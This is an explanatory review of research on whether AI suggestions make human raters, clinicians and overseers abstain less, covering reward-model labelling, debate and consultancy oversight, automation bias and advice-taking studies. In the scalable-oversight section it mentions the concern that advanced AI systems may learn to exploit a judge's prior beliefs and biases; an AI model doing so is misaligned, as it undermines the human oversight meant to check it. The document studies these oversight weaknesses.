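# Does AI assistance make human raters and overseers less willing to say they cannot judge?

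## What does it mean for a rater or overseer to abstain?

AI developers rely on people to judge things. Crowdworkers tag photographs, raters compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one, and doctors or content moderators check what a system has flagged. Most of these people can sometimes decline to judge: they answer "I don't know", mark a tie, or hand the case to someone else. Abstention means declining to give a substantive judgment on an item although someone asked for one. (An AI system can also withhold its advice on some items. That is AI abstention, a separate matter.)

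Raters and overseers increasingly see an AI suggestion, such as an answer, label or verdict, before they give their own. If suggestions make them abstain less, they give answers in cases where they would otherwise have abstained. Those answers end up in training data, medical records and safety reviews, where they look just like answers that people were sure of.

### Where the judgments go

Some verdicts feed directly into training. A preference label is a rater's verdict on which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual dataset as a list of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$: a prompt, the response the rater preferred, and the response the rater rejected. Developers use the triples to train a reward model, which gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between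 two scores sets the probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the model ranks the pairs roughly as the raters did. The developer then uses the scores to train the chatbot. Unlike answers to arithmetic problems, the labels are not ground truth, because two reasonable raters may disagree and a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Each triple must also mark one response as better, so a rater who cannot tell the two apart has no way to record that unless the developer adds one.

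Other judgments are part of scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge, often with AI help, supervises a more capable AI system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the supervised system. Two common protocols are debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge, and consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in much the same position as a consultancy judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises the concern that advanced systems may learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases. Judges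 in this setting almost by definition face questions they struggle to answer, so an honest judge should fairly often say "I can't tell."

### The forms abstention takes

The plainest form of abstention is an explicit "I don't know", but when people type freely, researchers still need a rule for what counts as one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people questions about films and counted blanks, statements of ignorance and random typing as abstentions, but a hedged "green?" as an answer. That seems right, because a grader can mark "green?" correct or incorrect.

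A skip button works the same way. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) sketches three interfaces for the question "Is this the Golden Gate Bridge?" One offers only yes and no, the next adds "I'm not sure", and the last adds grades such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure". In the graded version, a worker who picks the bottom level gives no answer, and a worker who picks any higher level has to give one. Abstaining therefore differs from giving a low confidence rating, which comes with an answer. A researcher can discard low-confidence answers afterwards, but then the researcher sets the cutoff instead of the rater.

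Ties are harder to classify. A rater might mark a tie after reading both responses closely and finding them equally good, which is a substantive judgment, or because they have no idea which is better. In *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, the company Cohere describes a five-point comparison scale with "Tie" in the middle and counts each tie as half a win. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a "Tie" option for equally good responses and a separate option, "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option still combines a judgment that both responses are bad with an inability to judge them.

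A weak preference is a low-confidence answer, not a tie, but the two are hard to tell apart. The scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) runs from "much better" through "slightly better" to "about the same". When ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, they favoured the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Some of the slight preferences probably came from people with no stable view.

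Professional scales often include an equivocal category, a middle grade for cases the evidence does not decide, such as PI-RADS 3 for suspected cancer on a prostate MRI. A radiologist can be confident that a scan belongs in that category, so choosing it also differs from having low confidence in a diagnosis. Escalation means passing the decision to a colleague, a specialist or a supervisor, so a reviewer who signs off despite private doubts has not escalated.

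### Coverage and selective accuracy

Coverage and selective accuracy describe the work of someone who may abstain. Coverage is the share of items on which the person gives a substantive answer, or one minus the abstention rate. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, also use coverage for machine classifiers, but pair it with selective risk, the average loss on the accepted cases. If the loss is one for each error and zero for each correct answer, selective accuracy is one minus selective risk.

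Suppose a rater receives 100 items, each with several possible labels. She labels 70, gets 63 right, and marks the other 30 "unsure", so her coverage is 70 percent and her selective accuracy is 90 percent. Then her employer removes the "unsure" button. She guesses on those 30 items, which adds 12 correct labels and 18 wrong ones to the dataset. Her coverage rises to 100 percent and her accuracy falls to 75 percent.

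An experiment that forces an answer on every item yields only the 75 percent. It cannot show whether the rater knew which 30 items to abstain on, so a study of accuracy under forced answering provides no direct evidence about abstention, with or without AI help. Agreement rates and confidence ratings don't provide direct evidence about it either.

### The answering threshold

Whether the employer was right to remove the button depends on the stakes. Say a correct answer is worth $g$, a wrong one costs $l$, and abstaining is worth zero. If the rater's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of giving it is

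$$pg - (1-p)l.$$

This is above zero when $p(g+l) > l$, so she should answer when

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. With equal stakes it is 0.5. If an error loses nine times as much as a right answer gains, it is $9/(1+9) = 0.9$. In the example, the 30 leftover items had a 40 percent chance of coming out right, so at equal stakes the rater should have skipped them. At nine to one, even her original 70 answers only break even, because the 63 right answers gain 63 points and the seven errors lose 63.

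*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing chatbots. The instructions would state a confidence level $t$, a right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a mistake would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of nine. Exams such as India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT penalised wrong answers earlier.

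Under the formula, a person choosing between two options has no reason to abstain when a correct answer gains as much as an error loses, because the better of two guesses is always at least 50 percent likely to be right. This applies to a rater choosing between two responses and to a judge choosing between two debaters. They have reason to abstain only if an error does more harm than a correct verdict does good, or if abstaining has some value of its own. On an open question, the best guess can be much less likely to be right. A person's best guess about a detail in a film may have a one-in-ten chance, and then abstaining is the better choice even with the equal ten-cent gains and losses that Marcoccia and colleagues offered.

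In practice, abstaining is rarely worth exactly zero. If its value is $a$, the condition becomes $p > (l+a)/(g+l)$. When a specialist is waiting to take the case, $a$ is positive and the threshold rises. For example, if $g$ and $l$ are both 1, an $a$ of 0.4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.7. The threshold falls if $a$ is negative, as it is when every abstention holds up a queue.

The rule comes from engineering. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to classify, to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Franc and colleagues credit Chow's 1970 paper with the version that penalizes each rejection. Under Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection, and the classifier answers when its best guess has a probability above $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case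 $c = 0.2$, where the threshold is 0.8. The formula above gives the same threshold when the penalty for an error is four times the reward for a right answer.

Someone running a labelling project might prefer to cap the error rate and get as many labels as possible, or to set a minimum coverage and get the fewest errors, rather than assign a penalty to each abstention. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy in all these cases is to answer when the expected loss is below some cutoff and abstain when it is above. Cases exactly at the cutoff may need to be decided at random. A manager who demands labels on 95 percent of items has therefore set a cutoff, probably without calculating it.

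### Do people follow the rule?

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) splits the decision to answer into two steps. In the first, monitoring, a person assesses how likely their best answer is to be right. In the second, control, the person compares that probability with a threshold set by the payoffs, then volunteers the answer or withholds it.

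To test this, researchers gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same quiz of 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. The second time, they could leave questions blank. Both groups won a shekel for each right answer, but one group lost a shekel for each wrong answer and the other lost ten. Among students who had to produce the answers from memory, 46.7 percent of answers were right when they had to answer everything. When they could leave questions blank, 76.4 percent of the answers they gave were right with the one-shekel penalty, and 88.1 percent with the ten-shekel penalty. But because they left some questions blank, the share of all 60 questions that they got right fell to about 38 percent.

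The formula gives thresholds of 0.50 and 0.91 for the two groups. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated the students' actual thresholds at 0.61 and 0.84 on average, so the heavier penalty raised the threshold, but by less than the formula gives. The researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay a net loss, which may have made the students less afraid of the heavier penalty. A simple cutoff on stated confidence accounted for 92 percent of the choices to give or withhold an answer.

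Their second experiment, with 30 students, included questions that tempt people into a confident mistake, such as the capital of Australia (many people say Sydney). On these questions, students gave their answers a 32 percent chance of being right on average, but only 12 percent were right. The estimated confidence threshold for answering was still about the same as for ordinary questions, 0.63 compared with 0.68. The students applied a reasonable cutoff, but their confidence was almost useless for judging whether they were right. Abstention can therefore fall because people feel surer or because they require less certainty before they answer. An AI suggestion could have either effect, and a count of "don't knows" alone cannot distinguish them.

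### What an abstention is good for, and what it costs

The most obvious use of an abstention is to send the case to a better judge. How well this works depends on why the person abstained. *Classification with Reject Option* separates ambiguity, where the case falls between two labels, from novelty, where the classifier has seen little or nothing like it. The same distinction applies to people. An ornithologist can help if a rater cannot name a bird because she knows little about birds, but not if the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell. In that case, someone needs to find a better photograph.

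Abstaining also keeps guesses out of the data. Shah and Zhou observed that crowdworkers typically earn money in proportion to the tasks they complete, so they answer questions they are unsure of. They let workers skip questions and based bonuses on hidden test questions with known answers. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies the bonus by $1/T$, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker with probability $p$ of being right multiplies the bonus by $p/T$ on average by answering, and so gains only if $p$ is above the chosen threshold $T$. In nine tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, error rates dropped significantly, often by half or more, at the same or lower cost. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. Workers got the skip button and the new payment rule together, so the experiments did not measure the effect of the button alone.

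Abstentions can also show where the evidence or the instructions fall short. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of chatbots, and found that ties concentrate in match-ups where the decisive votes split nearly evenly. Lee drops the ties from the main analysis because they don't show which model is better, but they do help identify close comparisons. Similarly, a cluster of "unsure" labels on one type of item is a good reason to reread the guidelines.

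But people also decline to judge for worse reasons. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists explanations from survey research for choosing "don't know" other than lack of knowledge. They include mixed feelings, a neutral view with no neutral option, failure to understand the question or scale, and satisficing, which means doing just enough to get through. In 2002 Krosnick and colleagues found that "no opinion" options attracted people who put little effort into the survey, and more of them on later questions. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) describes this as the conventional wisdom ever since and sets out to reassess it, noting that the data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews around 1990. It is also unclear how far a result about opinions applies to labelling, where there is often a right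 answer.

Abstaining takes time and money, because someone has to look at every escalated case again, and an item that three workers skip still has no label. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) treats this as a budgeting problem. An "unsure" option can save money by keeping out poor labels, or waste it, depending on how able the workers are and where the confidence threshold is set.

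Selective accuracy can help distinguish a careful rater from a lazy one, which a high abstention rate alone cannot do. The rater in the example would score 75 percent if forced to answer everything, but she reached 90 percent by choosing which 30 items to skip. If she had skipped 30 at random to finish early, she would have stayed at about 75 percent.

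## What does research on automation bias and advice-taking predict?

Researchers studied how people use machine advice long before chatbots existed, but almost none of them counted how often people declined to judge. Their findings are still relevant, because someone who relies heavily on a suggestion has little reason to say "I don't know". But two bodies of research disagree about how heavily people rely on advice. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough regard for contrary evidence, began in aviation and found that people follow machines too readily. Most studies of advice-taking, which measure how far people move from their own first judgment towards an adviser's, found that people move too little.

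### Errors of commission and omission

Airlines automated cockpits partly to reduce human error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes two new kinds of error that came with automation. People make errors of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it or despite other evidence against it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it.

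Skitka's team had 80 students use a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for six others.

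Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and all but one followed at least one. They still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

Neither error involves a change in how often students abstain. The gauges were always right, so a student who looked at them had no reason to be unsure. A student who made an omission error did nothing, which here amounted to reporting that all was well. Similarly, a content moderator who opens only the posts that a filter flags never says "I can't tell" about the rest, because she never looks at them.

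People might make commission errors because they look at the gauges but trust the computer more, or because they don't look at the gauges at all. To test which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with engine trouble. The computer advised shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated a problem with engine 2. Each student chose an engine in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable. Skitka concluded that the people who made commission errors in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges.

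If that is right, automation can reduce abstention without making raters more willing to guess. A rater who accepts a suggested label without studying the image does not see the blur or odd detail that would have made her hesitate. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, her monitoring has failed, but her threshold for answering may not have changed.

Making people answer for their work seems to help somewhat. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more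 likely to feel accountable. It also matters what people are accountable for, since a labeller whose manager counts finished items has a reason to accept the suggestion and move on.

Other remedies were less effective. In another simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced the errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors.

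Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research along with studies of complacency, in which operators monitor a machine too little because they assume it is working. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In their account, automation bias depends on similar lapses of attention and affects both experts and novices. This suggests that a reviewer with a long queue is at more risk than a judge who spends an hour on one question, even if both see the same suggestion.

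### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

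| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, while each of the other groups had 11, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

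The large fall doesn't show how much harm the suggestions did, because every reading came with a suggestion and nobody knows how many of those 12 images the radiologists would have got right alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can follow bad advice, but it can't reliably show how often they do so at work.

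In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The additional misses are omission errors much like those in the flight simulator.

### Why people usually discount advice

Psychologists who study advice-taking normally ask for an answer, show the person some advice, and ask again. They summarise the change as the weight of advice:

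$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a rater estimates that a photograph shows 200 people. An adviser says 300, and the rater changes her estimate to 230. Her weight of advice is $(230-200)/(300-200) = 0.3$. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

There is a standard for how much weight she ought to give. If her errors and the adviser's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises her expected squared error is

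$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{adviser}}^2},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the typical size of that person's errors. With equally good judges this is 0.5, so she should split the difference and say 250. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large as hers, it rises to $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, and she should say 280.

People in these experiments typically give advice a weight of around 0.3, even when the adviser is as good as they are. *Advice taking and decision-making*, a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, gives three explanations for this discounting. People know the reasons for their own opinion but often not the adviser's. They may anchor on their first answer and adjust too little from it. They also tend to believe their own judgment is better than other people's.

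Findings on advice from algorithms are mixed. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it afterwards, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people who had not seen the algorithm err gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, summarise the pattern by saying that people use algorithms less after seeing them err but often prefer them in structured tasks.

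When advice is wrong, it may not matter much whether people think it came from an AI or a human. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnoses suffered about equally under both attributions. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a credible adviser.

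### Professionals who barely moved

Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A much larger group of experts, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, behaved similarly in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw an AI rating beside their own and could move the slider. The researchers had told them the system was about 80 percent accurate, and had made it wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

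The average weight of advice was about 0.1. When the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right (1,384 cases), the dermatologist switched to the right answer only 10 percent of the time. When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong (569 cases), the dermatologist kept the right answer 86 percent of the time. Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65 percent. The dermatologists would have reached 79 percent if they had copied the AI every time.

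The dermatologists resisted bad advice mainly because they tended to resist all advice. They gave correct suggestions slightly more weight than incorrect ones, but when their initial answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, they still abandoned their answer 14 percent of the time.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), 12 dermatologists sorted images into melanomas and harmless moles, first alone and then with AI support. Their accuracy rose from 65.0 to 73.6 percent with the support. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they changed to the wrong answer 39 percent of the time.

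Differences in procedure may partly explain why the mammography result differs from that of Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists in the larger study recorded an answer before they saw the advice, and their answer stayed on the screen next to it. The radiologists saw a suggestion with each image from the start, so they had no recorded opinion to defend. Dratsch and colleagues had also built up the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row. No experiment here varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

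Even very good advice can fail to help. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped so little. The physicians may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

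### When there is no first answer to defend

The two literatures may conflict less about abstention than they appear to. Most explanations for why people discount advice require that they already have an opinion. Someone who has no idea when a film came out has no reasons to weigh against the AI's answer and no number to anchor on. The weight-of-advice formula doesn't apply to her either, because it needs a first answer. Experimenters usually require participants to give one, so someone who might have said "I don't know" has to guess before seeing the advice.

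Gino and Moore found in 2007 that people gave advice too little weight on easy tasks and too much on difficult ones. Abstentions mostly come from difficult items, so it is plausible that people will discount a suggestion when they have their own answer and adopt it when they would otherwise have abstained. A group could therefore have a low average weight of advice and still answer most of the items it would have abstained on without the advice.

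AI assistance might also have the opposite effect, because a suggestion that contradicts a weak opinion could leave someone less sure and so more inclined to pass the case on. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76 percent of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if they had thought a lesion benign and an AI called it malignant. If they had thought it malignant and the AI called it benign, 73 percent said they would be no less likely to take one. A biopsy provides more evidence before a decision, so it is closer to escalation than to diagnosis. But these are statements about what doctors would do, and doctors have a strong reason to fear missing a cancer. The argument also doesn't apply to raters who have no initial opinion for the AI to contradict.

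### Adopting answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with a chatbot, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven items adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

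Participants with AI access could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each item, with a short explanation. Participants didn't have to open the chat, or give their own answer before using it.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, a group with no AI got 45.8 percent of the items right. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent right when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the nearly half of items on which participants never opened the chat. When they did consult the chatbot, they followed correct answers 93 percent of the time and wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

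This is stronger evidence of harm than the mammography experiment because it includes a comparison with unaided participants. On the items where the AI was wrong, people did worse with its help than without it, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. But the size of the effect is specific to the set-up, because the chatbot was wrong on about half the items and its wrong answers were always the ones people find most tempting.

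Access to AI also raised people's average self-rated confidence in their answers, to 77 percent compared with 65 percent in the group without AI. More wrong suggestions did not significantly lower it. If people answer whenever their confidence passes a cutoff, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students mostly did, a rise of that size would make them abstain less.

The second experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per item. On one item without AI, accuracy was 32.6 percent with the time limit and 46.9 percent with no limit. Under the time limit, frequent users of the chatbot got 71.3 percent right when it was correct, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong. The limit reduced accuracy everywhere, but correct answers from the chatbot made up for the loss. People did not open the chat more often when their time was limited.

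In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every item whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20 to 42 percent. Shaw and Nave say that incentives and feedback reduced uncritical acceptance but did not eliminate it. Because they introduced the two together, the separate effect of the money is unknown, and the feedback would have taught people that the chatbot was often wrong.

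The same data also allow a less encouraging reading, because the incentives and feedback improved people's unaided work too. On the single item without AI, accuracy was 42.4 percent in the ordinary group and 64.2 percent in the motivated group, which received the incentives and feedback. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 30.7 and 45.5 percent, respectively. Wrong advice was thus associated with a drop of about 12 points in the ordinary group and about 19 in the motivated group. The difference between the drops is imprecise because the baselines rest on one item per person, but it gives no sign that motivation reduced the harm from wrong advice.

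Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after each item. Their ratings averaged 82 percent where AI was available and 78 percent where it was not, and were about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

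Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their experiments clearly show that people adopted the chatbot's answers, but it is partly an inference that they did so with little scrutiny. Someone could think about the chatbot's explanation and still fall for an error that also fools many people who have no chatbot. It can also be reasonable to accept an answer from a system that is usually right outside the laboratory. Either way, people with access to a chatbot were more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones.

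### How the experiments treat a missing answer

None of these results shows whether people abstained less, because the experiments measured which answer people gave and seldom let them decline to answer. In Skitka's engine problem, the only choices were engine 1 and engine 2. Shaw and Nave's participants typed into an open text box, so they could have written "I don't know", but that would not have counted as correct. In the timed experiment, running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

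The payments also discouraged abstention. In the third experiment, participants earned 20 cents for a right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. With $l = 0$, the answering threshold $l/(g+l)$ is zero, so even a random guess was worth submitting.

When clinicians can only accept or reject an AI recommendation, they may accept some that they doubt. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with an AI recommendation for every case, 11 of them wrong. The clinicians rated their trust in the wrong recommendations lower, yet accepted half of them. They had no option besides accepting or rejecting, and they gained ten points for the right choice and lost ten for the wrong one. Some probably had doubts that were too weak to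 justify a rejection but strong enough to choose "ask a colleague" if that had been an option. The researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, so if any clinician declined to judge, the data would show this as disagreement with the AI.

The slider that Küper and colleagues used came closest to letting participants decline to judge, since a dermatologist could leave it near the middle. But the researchers scored any position from 41 to 60 as incorrect. Suppose a dermatologist starts at 50 on a benign lesion, sees a mistaken AI rating of 80, and moves to 75. She has gone from undecided to wrong, but her accuracy score does not change. If the lesion is malignant and the AI is right, the same move counts as an improvement. Under this kind of scoring, measured accuracy rises when AI advice turns an undecided case into a correct answer, but does not fall when the advice turns one into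 a mistake.

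## Do people say "I don't know" less often when AI advice is available?

Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments, and people said "I don't know" less often when they had AI advice. People without AI abstained on 17 to 44 percent of questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI advice abstained on 1 to 8 percent. The advice was nearly always wrong, so most of the extra answers were wrong too. The drop appeared in every comparison, but one team ran all five experiments with the same six questions, and there is very little other direct evidence.

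### Six questions about films

The 3,132 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* or the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People seldom write about such details online, so language models tend to invent an answer. Participants typed answers in their own words and could decline any question.

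The advice came from StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, though participants never saw its name. Its answers wrongly placed a boar, a crocodile or a wolf on the pirate ship, which carries a griffin or sea monster. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted bad advice because good advice would have made the results hard to interpret. Someone who has just read the right answer has no reason to abstain, so a fall in abstention would be desirable.

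In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. From Study 1b onwards, the software instead showed one of three stored answers, picked at random. A few of these were acceptable under the scoring rules, such as one that described the turtle as green. Another said the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wore white shirts with blue trim, which the coders may not have accepted, although "white" alone would have passed. Someone who copied every stored answer would have scored about 6 percent, or 11 percent if the coders accepted the answer about the shirts.

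### The results

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without AI and the second for people with it. Where money was at stake, people gained or lost ten cents per answer. A dash marks something the researchers did not measure or report.

| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Abstained (%) | Correct (%) | Confidence (0–100) | Advice requests (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
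| 1a | 314 | No | 35.7 → 6.4 | – | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 43.6 → 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 812 in both rows | No | 17.3 → 1.4 | 27.6 → 10.0 | 29.6 → 75.9 | 5.44 |
| 2 | | Yes | 21.1 → 1.8 | 33.4 → 17.3 | 37.7 → 73.5 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 843 in both rows | No | 31.7 → 1.7 | 27.8 → 10.5 | – | 5.27 |
| 3 | | Yes | 40.7 → 7.8 | 26.9 → 16.0 | – | 4.53 |
| 4 | 853 in both rows | No | 34.5 → 1.2 | 27.1 → 7.2 | – | Shown unasked |
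| 4 | | Yes | 39.3 → 7.1 | 27.1 → 14.3 | – | Shown unasked |

In Studies 2 and 3, participants with no money at stake asked the AI for advice on about nine questions in ten, so the results mostly describe people who had just read an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the drop in "I don't know" responses to merely having access to AI, but the effect of having a chatbot available without using it remains unknown.

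In Study 4, participants could not choose whether to see the advice. It appeared beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear in search engines. Abstention fell about as much as it had in Study 3, so the drop does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice. This is probably the most relevant result for raters, who may be unable to choose whether their software shows them a suggestion.

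Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In Study 3 without stakes, access to AI raised the share of questions answered from 68 to 98 percent but lowered the share of correct answers from 27.8 to 10.5 percent. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so the AI's answers must have replaced many correct ones that people would otherwise have given. In all three experiments that measured correctness, people with AI and no stakes scored about as well as they would have by copying the AI's answers.

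The research on advice-taking suggested that people would adopt an AI's answer when they had none of their own. These participants also gave up answers they knew or could have reached. Like the radiologists in the mammography experiment, they had not recorded an opinion first.

### What the lost abstentions cost

The groups in Study 3 with money at stake show how much this matters. Their answers divided as follows, with wrong answers as the remainder after abstentions and correct answers.

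| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 40.7% | 7.8% |
| Right | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 32.4% | 76.2% |
| Coverage | 59.3% | 92.2% |
| Selective accuracy | 45% | 17% |

Selective accuracy is 26.9/59.3 without AI and 16.0/92.2 with it. The expected earnings per question, in cents, are

$$10(0.269) - 10(0.324) = -0.55 \quad \text{without AI},$$

$$10(0.160) - 10(0.762) = -6.02 \quad \text{with AI}.$$

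Over six questions, that comes to a loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

The unaided group's answers were right slightly less than half the time, so even they would have done a little better by leaving every question blank. The difference was small because they withheld an answer on two questions in five.

Most of the earnings gap between the groups comes from the drop in abstentions. With AI, the abstention rate was 32.9 percentage points lower and the share of right answers was 10.9 points lower. A participant loses ten cents by giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and 20 cents by giving a wrong answer instead of a right one, because they also miss out on the gain. The drop in abstentions therefore accounts for about 3.3 cents per question and the drop in right answers for about 2.2. These are group averages, so we can't tell from them what a particular participant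 would have typed without the AI.

### Did money bring "I don't know" back?

Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people abstain more and AI to weaken that effect. They preregistered this prediction for Studies 2, 3 and 4, and it failed in all three.

In Study 2, the instructions mentioned the payments only once, at the start, and the payments had no clear effect on abstention with or without AI. In Study 3, a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. The payments raised abstention by 8.9 points without AI and by 6.2 points with it, and these effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.51). In Study 4, the increase was 4.8 points without AI, which was not significant, and 6.0 points with it.

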